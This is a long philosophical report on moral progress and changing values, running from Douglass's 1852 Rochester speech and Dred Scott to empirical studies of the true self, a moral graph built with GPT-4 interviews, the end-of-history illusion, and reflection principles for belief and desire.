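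Taylor's test requires more than a person saying that everything has become clear, since a convert to a cult may say that too. The earlier confusion has to be real, and the move back has to be harder to describe as a gain. Joe could return to his old uncertainty only by forgetting something he now understands. A former cult member, by contrast, can often explain exactly how the group misled her, while the group can explain her departure only by calling her weak or wicked. But in larger moral disputes each side usually has some account of the other's mistake, and it may take a long time to find out whose account is better.

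### Frederick Douglass in Rochester

Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, relied on several of these standards in *What to the Slave is the Fourth of July?*, an Independence Day address he gave in Rochester, New York, on 5 July 1852. He praised the men who signed the Declaration of Independence, then asked what their achievement had to do with the people he represented. He imagined a listener advising him to argue more and denounce less, and replied that there was nothing left to argue because Americans had already conceded every point.

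Frederick Douglass said Americans had already conceded that a slave was a human being, because their laws treated him as one. In Virginia, seventy-two crimes carried the death penalty for a black man, but only two of these did for a white man. Southern states also punished people who taught slaves to read, and nobody makes such laws about cattle. Douglass said Americans had also conceded that a man owns his own body when they adopted the Declaration of Independence. He added that every person on earth knows their own enslavement would be wrong.

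Douglass also compared how Americans treated similar cases. The United States had declared the slave trade from Africa to be piracy, and kept a naval squadron off the African coast to stop it. But dealers bought people in Maryland and sold them in New Orleans, and their neighbours considered the business honourable. As a boy in Baltimore, Douglass had woken at night to the footsteps and cries of chained people on their way to the ships. He also pointed out that Americans gave banquets for refugees from oppression abroad while they hunted the fugitives from their own plantations.

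If other Americans accepted Douglass's argument, they would have to give up several things they still believed or tolerated. They could no longer consider the internal slave trade respectable. They would have to oppose the Fugitive Slave Law of 1850, which paid a judge ten dollars for sending a person into slavery and five for letting them go. Churches would have to stop teaching that God had ordained the relation of master and slave. Douglass used the Bible against them, quoting Isaiah's attack on people who keep religious festivals while their hands are full of blood. This is close to Walzer's picture of Amos. Near the end, Douglass also asked his audience to reread the Constitution, which he called a "glorious liberty document". Many abolitionists disagreed, believing it protected slavery.

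Douglass claimed more agreement than he had. A law that punishes slaves for their crimes shows that the lawmakers thought them morally responsible, but not that they thought them equal. Many white Americans believed that black people were human beings with souls and were also naturally fit for servitude. Douglass seems to have seen this gap, because straight after the argument from the criminal law he affirmed the "equal manhood" of black people and listed what they were doing, which included building ships and bridges, digging for gold in California, hunting whales in the Pacific, and working as lawyers, doctors and teachers. The list is evidence against the belief that they were naturally fit for servitude, so his argument relied on correcting an error as well as on applying a shared principle. For many people outside the hall, that error may have been the real obstacle.

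The five or six hundred people inside were easier to convince. They had paid to hear Douglass, a famous abolitionist, speak at the invitation of a women's anti-slavery society. They applauded loudly and ordered seven hundred copies of the speech on the spot. He told them that the country needed "fire" rather than "light", meaning that people lacked the will to act on what they knew.

V0, the values of most white Americans in 1852, included both a professed belief in human liberty, which favoured abolition, and a settled acceptance of slavery, which opposed it. A claim that V0 supports a change therefore raises the questions of which part of V0 supports it and why that part should prevail over the rest. Douglass thought that Americans were more deeply committed to liberty than to slavery, but the Civil War suggests that many of them were not.

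### Restoring consistency in the other direction

Five years after Douglass's speech called American politics "flagrantly inconsistent", Chief Justice Roger Taney noticed the same mismatch between principle and practice but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued in the Dred Scott case that if the Declaration's framers had meant to include black people, their conduct would have been "utterly and flagrantly inconsistent" with their principles. Since he took the framers to be honourable men, he concluded that they had not meant to include black people. Other defenders of slavery rejected the principle of equality itself. John C. Calhoun told the Senate in 1848 that the idea that all men are born free and equal was false and dangerous. In 1861 Alexander Stephens, the vice-president of the Confederacy, said that Jefferson's generation had been wrong to assume that the races were equal, and that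 the new government rested on the opposite idea.

All three men removed an inconsistency, so consistency alone cannot have favoured abolition. The woman who does not crate dogs but eats pork faces the same choice, because she could become consistent either by giving up pork or by ceasing to care about dogs.

Kumar and Campbell reply that well-informed people who can reason with one another in good conditions will tend to resolve inconsistencies in favour of inclusion and equality. This is plausible for slavery. Taney and Stephens needed a relevant difference between the races to exclude black people from the Declaration without being arbitrary, and the difference they relied on did not exist. So consistency favoured inclusion more clearly once people combined it with accurate beliefs. May is more cautious about how often the conditions hold. He thinks Americans who resolved their inconsistency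 about gay people by accepting them could have resolved it the other way if gay people had not already been trusted and loved members of so many communities. He also cites evidence that increased contact between groups sometimes worsens hostility.

Accurate beliefs help less in deciding whether to care more about pigs or less about dogs. Someone who decides that neither animal matters has made no factual mistake that anybody could point out. People usually avoid this conclusion because they are surer that tormenting a dog is wrong than that confining a pig is fine, so they revise their view about pigs. This seems reasonable, but it relies on the strength of their convictions, and a pig farmer's convictions may be strongest where his income is at stake. People who also value inclusion have a further reason to care more about pigs rather than less about dogs.

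Taking an advantage away from a favoured group is sometimes an improvement. French nobles before 1789 were exempt from the main direct tax. Reformers could have made the system consistent by exempting everyone, but the state needed revenue, and almost nobody now regrets that the nobles lost their privilege. To choose between extending an advantage and abolishing it, people have to decide whether everyone should have it or nobody should, and they can't learn this just from the fact that the two groups are treated differently.

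### When the standards conflict

May gives several examples in which inclusion conflicts with something else that people count as progress. Those who think women should be free to end a pregnancy usually have to deny that a fetus has the moral status of a person. Opponents of abortion want to include the fetus in the moral circle, and Georgia law now lets parents claim a tax credit for one. Both sides can describe their position as progress, one in liberty and the other in inclusion. Many conservatives also want to keep counting patients in a persistent vegetative state as full persons.

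Inclusion can also conflict with loyalty. Letting same-sex couples marry requires little of anyone else. But extending moral concern to more people may also create duties to help them, and people have limited time and money. May observes that a parent who spends every evening campaigning for strangers has less time for their own child's school, and that moving to a more integrated neighbourhood may mean a worse-funded school. He concludes that a theory of moral progress has to take such losses into account, not that people should do less for strangers.

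Heng (2024), in *Moral change*, objects more broadly to philosophers who describe moral history as problem-solving. When people act on some of their values, they often neglect others, which creates unexpected difficulties. On this view, a generation that solves a problem by its own standards may leave its successors with a different kind of problem. Kitcher's approach can allow for this, since he does not expect the problems to run out, but a society then cannot measure its progress just by counting the problems it has solved.

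A change for the better can also come about by bad means. Buchanan and Powell contrast the abolition of slavery in the British Empire, which they describe as bloodless, with abolition in the United States, which came through a war that killed around 700,000 combatants. British abolition was bloodier than they suggest, since colonial forces and courts in Jamaica killed hundreds of slaves after the rebellion of 1831–32. Still, most people would prefer to reach the same result peacefully. Buchanan and Powell suggest that if peaceful reform became common enough, people might stop counting violent change as progress at all, which would be a change in their standard for progress.

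Buchanan and Powell reject the idea of settling these conflicts by describing an ideal society and judging every change by whether it brings us closer to it. They use an argument from the philosopher Gerald Gaus. If the ideal resembles present society, we can judge it fairly well, but it will probably reflect our blind spots. If it is very different, we know too little about life in it to be confident that it is ideal. Buchanan and Powell prefer small improvements, together with serious attention to what disadvantaged people say and tolerance for groups that experiment with other ways of living. They admit that small improvements may leave the deepest injustices untouched.

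Buchanan and Powell also doubt that moral progress has a single measure. Nobody has managed to derive the whole of morality from one principle, so there is little reason to expect one principle to explain every improvement. If they are right, V0 will often rank possible changes only partially. A society with several directional standards can clearly approve a change that is better by at least one of them and worse by none. By our present standards, the abolition of slavery was such a change, because we do not think slaveholders' loss of power over other people made anything morally worse. If a change is better by one standard and worse by another, and people have no view about which standard matters more in that case, there may be no fact about whether their present values support the change.

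### Changes that narrowed morality

Some of the changes that people now admire narrowed the range of conduct treated as a moral matter. In eighteenth-century England, a gentleman's peers thought he had a duty to challenge anyone who seriously insulted him to a duel. Christian authorities long condemned lending at interest, and until recently most people in Western countries thought sex before marriage was wrong. Few people there now recognize a duty to duel, and many regard interest and premarital sex as ordinary parts of life. These changes did not bring anyone new into the moral circle or lead people to apply the old rules more fully.

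Heng recounts the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's argument that a desire for honour helped to end duelling in England and foot-binding in China, once people came to see these practices as shameful. The same desire still leads some families in Pakistan to kill their daughters. A reformer who wants to deepen the concept of honour and one who wants to abolish it could both point to good precedents.

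Some beings have also lost moral standing. *The Narrowing Circle*, an essay by Gwern, questions whether the moral circle has expanded overall. According to *The Narrowing Circle (Gwern)*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, some groups receive more moral consideration than they used to and others receive less, so what looks like progress may be a series of shifts. For example, people in many societies have thought they owed a great deal to dead ancestors and local gods, but their descendants often feel they owe them little.

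Defenders of the standards can explain many of these changes without appealing to inclusion. If there are no local gods, people who stop making offerings to them have corrected a factual error. A sexual prohibition that protects nobody restricts people's liberty for no benefit, so they gain by dropping it. The case of the dead is harder to explain this way, because the dead did exist and people still disagree about whether anyone can wrong them. It can also be difficult to tell whether a rule protects anybody. Buchanan and Powell count the removal of unjustified prohibitions as a form of progress, but they say people might do better to keep the rule against having children outside marriage in an unjust society that gives poor single mothers little support. This is one reason they regard every item on their list of kinds of progress as provisional.

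### Reading the standards back into history

Douglass told his audience that it was "exceedingly easy" to say in 1852 that America had been right in 1776. Everybody said so, including people who would have sided with the king. People who live after a moral conflict usually learn its history from the winners, which raises a doubt about the directional standards. Perhaps people today conclude that progress consists in inclusion because many of the changes that produced their own values involved it. If the Confederacy had won, its schoolchildren might have learned that moral progress consists in recognizing natural differences, and that Stephens's speech marked the country's correction of its founders' mistake.

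The doubt would be weaker if there were good evidence that people changed their minds because of the standards. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* finds very little such evidence. Kumar and Campbell cite three papers on the order in which people consider moral dilemmas to show that consistency reasoning changes moral opinions. In one of the experiments, people were more likely to give the same verdict on two ways of sacrificing one person to save five if they first considered the one that involved direct physical contact. Kumar and Campbell think these people noticed that the cases were alike. But there are other explanations, and the change in opinion was much smaller than giving up a belief in slavery. Considering the contact case first moved the average rating of the other case by only half a point on a seven-point scale.

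The historical evidence has gaps too. Defenders of moral reasoning would have to show that the same individuals learned more about a mistreated group and then became more tolerant of it, not just that both changes occurred in the population. They would also have to rule out a third factor that explains both changes, such as rising prosperity or pressure to conform. *Let’s not get ahead of ourselves* finds that they have not shown this for any of the cases they discuss. It concludes that nobody yet knows whether moral reasoning directly causes moral progress on a large scale.

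A standard can still be a good measure of a change that it did not cause. If a country abolished slavery only because slavery was no longer profitable, the freed people would be no less free, and the country would still be closer to living by its professed belief in liberty. The winners also did not invent the standards afterwards. Douglass appealed to consistency and to the Declaration thirteen years before the United States abolished slavery, when his side was losing. But people remember him partly because his side won. American temperance campaigners also spoke of freeing people from bondage, in their case to drink, and they persuaded the country to prohibit alcohol in 1920. The country repealed the ban in 1933, and few people now include it in a history of moral progress. A fair test of the standards would have to include the causes that people argued for in the same terms and later abandoned.

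If historians have picked their examples to fit, the past gives us less reason to expect that values will keep moving towards inclusion or consistency. Surveys of changing moral opinion also bear on that question. We may also have less reason to think the standards are correct, but the objection does not show that people don't hold them. Someone who wants her great-grandchildren to be more consistent than she is would approve if they closed the pig farms for the sake of consistency, even if her own concern for dogs is only a fashion that happened to last.

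## Evidence on how people judge changes in values

Researchers have seldom asked people directly which changes in values they would count as growth. More often, they have asked related questions, such as whether a change reveals who someone really is, or which way public opinion will move in the next twenty years. The answers suggest that people distinguish better changes from worse ones, but partly by checking whether the new values match their own.

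### Whether a change reveals the true self

Readers of *A Christmas Carol* tend to feel that the generous Scrooge was there all along, but few would say that a generous man who became a miser had finally found himself. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), in *Value Judgments and the True Self*, tested this reaction in a series of studies, the first two with 130 and 201 participants. They concluded that people believe in a "true self" that is fundamentally good, and that observers' own moral values influence what they see as another person's true self.

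Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated those two studies with 803 Americans. Participants imagined someone unlike themselves in almost every way whose behavior had changed. The changes involved things like drinking, business practices and the treatment of ethnic minorities. Some participants read that the person had improved and others read about the reverse change, so the topic alone could not explain a difference in their answers. Participants rated how true the changed person was being to the deepest part of their being, on a scale up to 9. Good changes averaged 6.81, morally neutral ones, such as a new taste in computers, averaged 5.74, and bad ones averaged 5.23.

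These results confirm the original finding, but the effect was smaller. Partial eta squared, a measure of how much of the variation in answers an effect accounts for, fell from 0.39 to 0.20 when participants had to choose between the true self, a "surface self" learned from society, and neither. They chose the true self for an average of 2.72 of the four good changes, but also for 2.14 of the four bad ones. So people are only somewhat more likely to see the true self in a good change than in a bad one, and they do not dismiss bad changes as superficial.

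The second study used changes that liberals and conservatives judge differently. Four were in a conservative direction, such as from atheism to religion or from homosexuality to heterosexuality, and four were in a liberal direction, such as from sexism to a belief in equality. Participants rated whether something deep within the person had always been calling them to the new way of life. On average, the 414 liberals rated the liberal changes 6.11 and the conservative ones 4.89, while the 218 conservatives rated the liberal changes 5.57 and the conservative ones 6.63. This difference was much larger than in the original study. It might have been larger still without one of the "liberal" changes, from greed to generosity, which most conservatives also welcome.

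Suppose a man who used to date men joins a church and marries a woman. A conservative neighbour says that he has found himself, and a liberal one says that he has given in to pressure. Both seem to be judging how he changed, but they may just be judging what he changed to. Knobe's doubt about the heroin user was of this kind. The study does not prove that the neighbours have no standards for how people should change, because participants learned nothing about how the change happened. The liberal might believe that people usually give up same-sex relationships under pressure, and might judge the case differently if she knew that this man had not. But that belief may itself come from her view of the result.

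Kevin Tobia (2015) found a related asymmetry in *Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect*. Gage was a nineteenth-century railway foreman whose character reportedly changed after an explosion drove an iron rod through his skull. Some participants read about a kind man who became cruel after a similar accident, and others read about a cruel man who became kind. Participants were more inclined to say the man was no longer the same person if he had become worse. Parfit's young Russian called his ideals essential to him. If people tend to treat whatever they admire in themselves as essential, his saying that he would no longer be himself without those ideals may add little to saying that he would be worse.

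### Asking whether a change is a gain in wisdom

A more direct method is to show people a move from one value to another and ask whether it is an improvement. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, did this with a sample of 500 Americans representative by age, sex and political affiliation. They wanted to find values that a chatbot could follow when it answers difficult questions. They did not want a simple vote, because they think that people's values improve with experience and that a vote would favour average opinion over the views of the people who have learned most.

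Each participant first chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. The third asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If someone began with a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder", the model could ask about choices they had made, or about a person they admired and what that person would pay attention to.

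The interview was meant to separate values from other grounds for a choice. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend. She may check that the place is open and that it allows an intimate conversation, but only the second concern reflects something she cherishes. At the end of the interview, the model wrote a short description of the participant's value on a "values card", which the participant could edit. One value from the abortion question was helping the girl find people with more life experience who could give her perspective.

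GPT-4 then picked pairs of related values and wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one to the other. Each participant read three of these stories and said whether the person had become wiser. Drawing on Charles Taylor's idea that a change of view can remove an error, the researchers defined one value as wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other there. The new value might clarify what mattered about the old one, or balance it against something else that matters. For example, participants agreed that it was wiser to help users articulate their own understanding than to give them a list of diverse viewpoints.

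Wherever a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the value judged less wise to the one judged wiser and labelled it with the context. The resulting network, which they call a moral graph, contained 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's early search results. Each value passes on most of its score, split equally among the values its arrows point to. Its own score is the total it receives from other values plus a small fixed amount. If some people judge A wiser than B, and others judge C wiser than A, both judgments raise C's score, even though nobody compared C with B.

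In 60 of the interviews about abortion, the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these interviews was one the researchers call "Informed Autonomy". It rose in the PageRank order as they added more participants' judgments, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. The researchers hope this means the method can bring out expertise without anyone appointing experts. But this is only one value on one topic, and an opponent of abortion might not accept that considering one makes somebody an expert on its ethics.

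The moral graph measures higher-order values more directly than the true-self studies do, because participants judge a change and not just a person who has changed. Some evidence also suggests that they did more than favour their own views. The researchers showed each participant one value that others had voted wiser than theirs and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% agreed that their own value had ended up in a fair position. If people counted a change as growth only when it led to what they already believed, more of them should have objected. But people can accept a result as fair without agreeing with it, as voters can when their candidate loses an election.

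Participants may have agreed about direction partly because of the stories. GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change seem a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. A test would be to give another group the same two values with an equally persuasive story for the opposite change. The researchers also report that the graph had only one small cycle, meaning a chain of judgments that leads back to where it started. But the graph had only 100 arrows, while its 85 values form 3,570 possible pairs, so there were few opportunities for a cycle to appear.

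The interviews may also have removed much of the disagreement before anyone voted. A woman who begins by saying that abortion is murder may finish with a card about supporting someone in distress, which her opponents can endorse. The researchers regard her first statement as ideology and the card as her value. Participants whose first answers sounded ideological were no less likely than others to say the process had captured what they cared about, which supports the researchers' view. But the woman may also value the life of the fetus for its own sake, and a card about how to talk to the girl leaves that out.

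People may agree with some of the cards because the cards are so general. When participants chose which values would be wise to apply to their question, they picked cards written for other questions as often as cards written for their own, about 38% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations, but it could also mean that the cards would suit almost any situation. They also say the method may work less well in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria or China.

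### Which positions gain support

If most people share a standard for moral improvement, it might show in how public opinion changes. In *The connection between moral positions and moral arguments drives opinion change*, Strimling and colleagues (2019) looked for such a pattern. They started from the idea that liberals and conservatives both respond to arguments about harm and fairness, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity persuade mainly conservatives. If people sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument of a kind they accept, a position with better harm and fairness arguments than its rival should gain support in both groups, and gain it faster the greater its advantage.

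To test this, the researchers asked Americans which kinds of argument applied to each side of many moral issues, and compared the answers with 44 years of opinion polls. Their predictions were accurate. For example, support for gay rights grew especially fast. Gay rights are easy to defend by appealing to fairness, while many arguments against them appeal to religious authority or purity.

This gives some support to the idea that values will keep moving in a direction many people already favour. It also eases the worry that historians choose their examples to fit, since the researchers applied one measure to a long list of issues. But they collected the ratings after most of the change had happened, so some people may connect gay rights with fairness because they had already come to support them. Polls also record first-order opinions. A man may drop his objection to same-sex marriage after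 hearing that it is unfair to his niece, without having any view on whether arguments from fairness should change a society's values.

### Imagining future values

People have to imagine a future change to approve of it, and they may imagine a future too much like the present. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 to rate the importance of ten basic values, such as success and security. The participants were visitors to the website of a French television programme about happiness, and 82% were women. Half rated the values again as they would have ten years earlier, and half as they expected to in ten years' time. The researchers then compared, for example, the changes that 30-year-olds predicted with those that 40-year-olds remembered.

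At every stage of adult life, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. The gap was smaller among older participants but still clear in those over fifty. Quoidbach and colleagues suggest that most people think their present values are admirable, and so are reluctant to imagine losing them. People may also find it hard to imagine new values in detail, and mistake this difficulty for a sign that change is unlikely.

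The older group might have exaggerated how much they had changed. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the researchers relied on memory when they should have measured actual change. The researchers had partly addressed this for personality, using an American survey that tested 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. The two tests correlated at 0.52, with a higher correlation meaning less change. Among the researchers' own participants, present personality correlated at 0.51 with remembered personality and at 0.65 with predicted personality. This suggests that participants remembered roughly the right amount of change but predicted too little, although the comparison is between French television viewers and Americans. The researchers did not make a similar comparison for values.

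A second objection is that people can expect to change a great deal without knowing how. The journalist Berreby reports a version of it from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who pointed out that such people can be right not to predict any particular change. Suppose a woman is certain that in ten years security will matter to her either one point more or one point less, and thinks both equally likely. Her best single prediction is her present rating, so the researchers would record a predicted change of zero, even though she is under no illusion that her values will stay the same. In symbols, if X is the change in her rating, |E(X)| is 0 but E|X| is 1, where E is the expected value.

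Quoidbach and colleagues also partly addressed this by asking a separate group of 1,163 adults only how much they had changed "as a person" over the last ten years, or would change over the next ten. These participants did not have to predict any particular change, but they still expected less change than older people reported. So the illusion is probably real for change in general, but its size for values is uncertain. The study also did not ask whether people welcomed the changes in their values.

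People also tend to expect that others will come to agree with them. Rogers, Moore and Norton (2017), in *The Belief in a Favorable Future*, asked 254 Americans for their opinions on nine topics, from abortion to soft drinks, and for their predictions of how other people's opinions would change. Depending on the topic, between 64% and 91% expected opinion to move towards their own. Of those who wanted abortion to be easier to obtain, 91% thought that more Americans would want this in twenty years, compared with only 47% of those who wanted it to be harder. Many people on at least one side must be wrong, though the survey cannot show which side. Many people can also foresee a change they would dislike, as the 47% did.

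Some of this might reflect careless answers or general optimism, so the researchers offered 602 people money for accurate predictions of support for Donald Trump among participants in the same survey a year later. His supporters thought that 49% of the group supported him at the time and that 57% would in a year. His opponents thought the figure would fall from 37% to 29%. In another study, with 824 people in four countries, people in China, Japan and the United Kingdom also tended to expect others to move toward their own views, but the researchers found no significant effect in the Netherlands.

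People were more likely to expect others to come to share their view when they thought of it as objectively correct. Rogers and colleagues asked 277 people whether they preferred Apple or Android phones. Some then wrote about why a sensible person might share their preference, and others about why a sensible person might prefer the alternative. In the first group, 85% predicted that their preferred phone would be the more popular one in five years, compared with 70% in the second. Many people regard their moral convictions as more objective than their taste in phones, so they may be especially likely to expect their descendants to share those convictions.

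This makes advance approval of changes in values harder to interpret. Suppose a pig farmer says he would trust his great-grandchildren to improve on his morality. He may mean that he would accept their conclusions about pigs even if they closed his farm, or he may be picturing great-grandchildren who have come to share all his views, including that nothing is wrong with the farm. In the second case, he has approved a much narrower range of changes than his words suggest. An interviewer could find out which he means by asking whether he would still trust descendants who reasoned carefully and then rejected one of his firmest convictions.

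### Answers that change within two weeks

All these studies treat a person's answer as a fair sample of what that person thinks, but people may answer differently a few days later. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, including how many dependent children they had, how much they used to drink, and how many years of life they would gain. Each session contained 60 such choices. Six of these came up twice in every session, with the patients and their details in a new order each time.

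The researchers analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. When people faced the same choice repeatedly, they gave their less frequent answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the choice. Someone answering at random would do so a little over a third of the time, so on the hardest choices people were more than half as inconsistent as if they had guessed. They were most consistent when nearly every consideration favoured the same patient. The sample may be unusual, because most of the 1,410 people who took part dropped out or failed the attention checks.

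Some of the instability looked more like a change of mind. Keswani and colleagues used each person's choices in a session to estimate how much weight they gave to each fact about the patients. The estimates from two of a person's sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Many of the steadier participants came to rely on fewer facts as the study went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or got tired of reading eight facts about each patient.

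The researchers argue that an AI system meant to follow people's moral preferences should take account of the first kind of change and ignore the second. They admit that they cannot tell the two apart from people's choices alone, so they recommend also asking for reasons. Suppose a participant counts heavy drinking against a patient on Monday but not on Friday. Her values may have developed if she explains that she has since thought of her brother and now sees alcoholism as an illness, but not if she says she stopped reading that line. The people who judged the stories for the moral graph did so in a single session, with a median length of 15 minutes, so nobody knows how many would have given the same verdict a week later.

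## Approval before a change and approval after it

When a person's values change over thirty years, the earlier and later person may have little in common, and each may have a view about the change. The philosopher Simon Blackburn separates these two views in *Truth and A Priori Possibility* (2009), part of a dispute with Andy Egan over whether a person's most basic moral views could be mistaken. Advance approval is approval of a change from the standpoint a person holds before it happens, and approval in hindsight is approval from the standpoint they hold afterwards. In this report, "V0 approves the change to V1" always refers to advance approval.

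A person may approve of a change in their values before it happens, after it happens, at both times or at neither. A timid student hopes to become someone who speaks up for other people, and at forty she does and is glad of it, so she approves at both times. A junior doctor who lies awake after every death on the ward wants to care less. Ten years later he sleeps well but thinks his patients have lost something because of the change, so he approved only beforehand. A woman of twenty who would be ashamed to become a churchgoer finds God in middle age and calls it the best thing that ever happened to her, so she approves only afterward. A recruit who fears that war will make him indifferent to killing may find that it has and be ashamed, so he approves at neither time.

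Many changes fit none of these descriptions, because the person had no view beforehand. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a post on the blog Open for Debate, mentions people who were fairly indifferent to raising a child and became devoted to the child after it arrived.

### The gallery and the spiral of decline

Blackburn imagines a visitor to a gallery who approves of each change in her taste, though none of her original taste survives. Suppose she arrives loving bright pictures of sunsets. She comes to prefer quieter landscapes, then pictures with hardly any subject, and she leaves admiring plain grey canvases and finding the sunsets unbearable. If someone had asked her at the door whether she wanted to end up admiring grey canvases, she would have dismissed the idea. But if she came to educate her eye, she did approve in advance of letting careful looking change her taste,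 wherever that led.

Blackburn also describes a spiral of decline, in which a person gets worse and, as a symptom of his decline, becomes more satisfied with himself. For example, a journalist might at first check every fact, later check only those that somebody might dispute, and end up inventing quotations and thinking his more careful colleagues timid. He can describe his development as warmly as the gallery visitor describes hers.

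His approval in hindsight is weak evidence because he would probably approve whether his values had improved or got worse. Suppose 95% of people whose values have improved approve of the change afterwards, and so do 90% of people whose values have got worse. Learning that someone approves then raises the odds that their values improved by only about 6% (95/90 ≈ 1.06), while learning that they disapprove halves those odds (5/10). So regret may be worth taking seriously even when approval is weak evidence.

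There is some reason to think the first two figures really are close together. Voorhoeve points out in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* that being committed to a cause, such as ending world poverty, includes wanting to go on caring about it. Someone who acquires a new commitment will therefore tend to approve of having it. Someone who acquired the opposite commitment would tend to approve of that one, so approval in hindsight can favour two incompatible changes equally.

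Hindsight does have one advantage, because the later person has lived with the new values that the earlier one could only imagine. The woman who found God knows what going to church is like, while her idea of it at twenty may have come from films. Her later approval counts for more if it rests on things she has learned that would also have impressed her at twenty.

### Believing something and welcoming its loss

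Approving a change of opinion in advance can look incoherent when a person already has a firm opinion. If a doctor believes that a drug works, then in her view anyone who comes to reject that belief has moved from truth to error, so it seems odd for her to say that she might improve by rejecting it herself.

The oddity disappears once we distinguish her commitment to the belief from her commitment to a way of testing it. Suppose she is 90% confident that the drug works, and she is about to run a trial that gives the right answer 95% of the time, whether or not the drug works. She expects a positive result with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, and it would raise her confidence to about 99%. A negative result, with probability 0.14, would lower it to 0.045/0.14, or about 32%. Because she trusts the trial more than her present opinion, she can believe now that the drug works and also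 think that, if the trial led her to doubt it, the doubt would be an improvement.

People can take the same attitude to a moral belief. A pig farmer may be convinced that there is nothing wrong with close confinement and still think that, if he changed his mind after spending a year among the animals and hearing the best arguments on both sides, he would probably have learned something. He approves in advance of a change he does not expect. He need not do this for all his convictions. If he thought the year might persuade him that torturing children is acceptable, he would conclude that something had gone wrong with the year. He is more committed to the belief that torturing children is wrong than to the method, and most of us would say he should be.

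### Reflection principles for belief and desire

The doctor's confidence already takes account of what she may come to believe. If we average her two possible later opinions, weighting each by its probability, we get 0.86 × 0.994 + 0.14 × 0.321, which is 0.9 again. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a general rule of this kind, the reflection principle, which Schwarz (2008), in *Desire Reflection*, writes as

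P₁(A | P₂(A) = x) = x.

P₁(A) is a person's present degree of belief in A, and P₂(A) is their later one. Reflection requires that, supposing they will later believe A to degree x, they believe it to degree x now. This is because if you will come to believe something by responding rationally to new evidence, such evidence exists, and its existence is itself evidence. Schwarz adds the usual exception that if you know a blow to the head will leave you believing tomorrow that the Earth is flat, you have no reason to believe it today. Reflection therefore already depends on the person approving, in advance, of how the belief will change.

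The counterpart for desire replaces degrees of belief with degrees of desire:

D₁(A | D₂(A) = x) = x.

If you know that you will learn something tomorrow that makes you desperate to spend next weekend in Hamilton, you should already want to go there. In *No Regrets* (2008), the philosopher Frank Arntzenius uses a different version of this principle, which says that how much a person wants something now should equal how much they expect, on average, to want it later.

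Schwarz gives a counterexample to the averaged version. Mary can pay a dollar for a lottery ticket that has a 50% chance of winning $1,000. If she doesn't buy one, an administrative error still gives her one chance in ten thousand of winning. Buying is obviously sensible. Later, when she has forgotten whether she bought a ticket, she learns whether she has won. Either way, she will hope that she didn't buy one, since she would then be a dollar richer. So Mary can be certain in advance that she will hope she didn't buy the ticket, and still be right to buy it. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce also holds, against Arntzenius, that people can rationally choose what they know they will regret.

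Mary wants money throughout, and only her information changes. A change in basic values causes a deeper problem. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, mention a philosopher who wants to fill a gap in the literature and decides to write a book on preference change when she learns that there are few introductions to it. Her new desire depends on a fact that already matters to her, so if she foresaw learning it, she would have reason to want to write the book now. If she instead lost her taste for philosophy and took up carpentry, her new desire might not depend on any such fact. Predicting that she will love carpentry doesn't show her that it serves anything she cares about now. In slides by Joyce (2009), a weak form of desire reflection covers only desires that change solely because the person has taken account of new evidence, so it doesn't apply to the carpenter.

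Someone who thinks that values can be correct or incorrect might still treat her later self as an expert on what is worth doing, just as the doctor treats the trial as a guide to the drug. But she would need a reason to think that her later self will judge better, and the fact that she will think so then is no more help to her than it was to the journalist. She may also be able to choose what her later self will value. If business school would make her love banking and art school would make her love art, she cannot decide where to enrol by deferring to her future values.

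### From struggling artist to successful banker

Voorhoeve examines what a choice of this sort implies for theories that measure a person's welfare by how far they get what they want. Paul is a struggling artist who thinks a life devoted to art is better than any other. If he goes to business school, he will become a successful banker and lose his appreciation of art. Voorhoeve describes Paul's view of this prospect using "extended preferences", which rank combinations of a situation and the preferences a person would have in it. A person's "limited preferences", by contrast, rank situations on the assumption that their preferences stay the same.

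Paul, an artist, rates combinations of a life and preferences on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. He rates his present life at 0.8, so he would be indifferent between keeping it and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best combination (being a successful artist who loves art) and a 20% chance of the worst (being a struggling artist with a banker's preferences). He rates life as a contented, successful banker at 0.3, but once he is that banker, he will rate it at 1. Voorhoeve stipulates that nobody coerces or deceives Paul and that he does not object to how the change comes about, either as an artist or as a banker.

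If we judge each life by the preferences Paul has while living it, the change takes him from 0.8 to 1 and counts as a gain. But this ignores his present interest in what sort of person he becomes, and even implies that money for business school would do him more good than money that helped him keep his love of art. If we judge both lives by his present preferences, he falls from 0.8 to 0.3. Once he is a happy banker, we then have to tell him that he is badly off according to values he gave up long ago, and that he would benefit from a chance to recover them, though he would refuse it.

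Compromising between Paul's earlier and later preferences does not help much. We might weight each set by how long he holds it. If he was an artist for thirty years and has been a banker for ten, this could imply that evening classes in art appreciation would improve his life, although he now sees no value in them. Voorhoeve concludes that we should measure welfare partly by a list of goods that people with different values can recognize, such as health, leisure and success in one's main endeavours. He would include in this list whatever helps people keep or develop the values they want to have.

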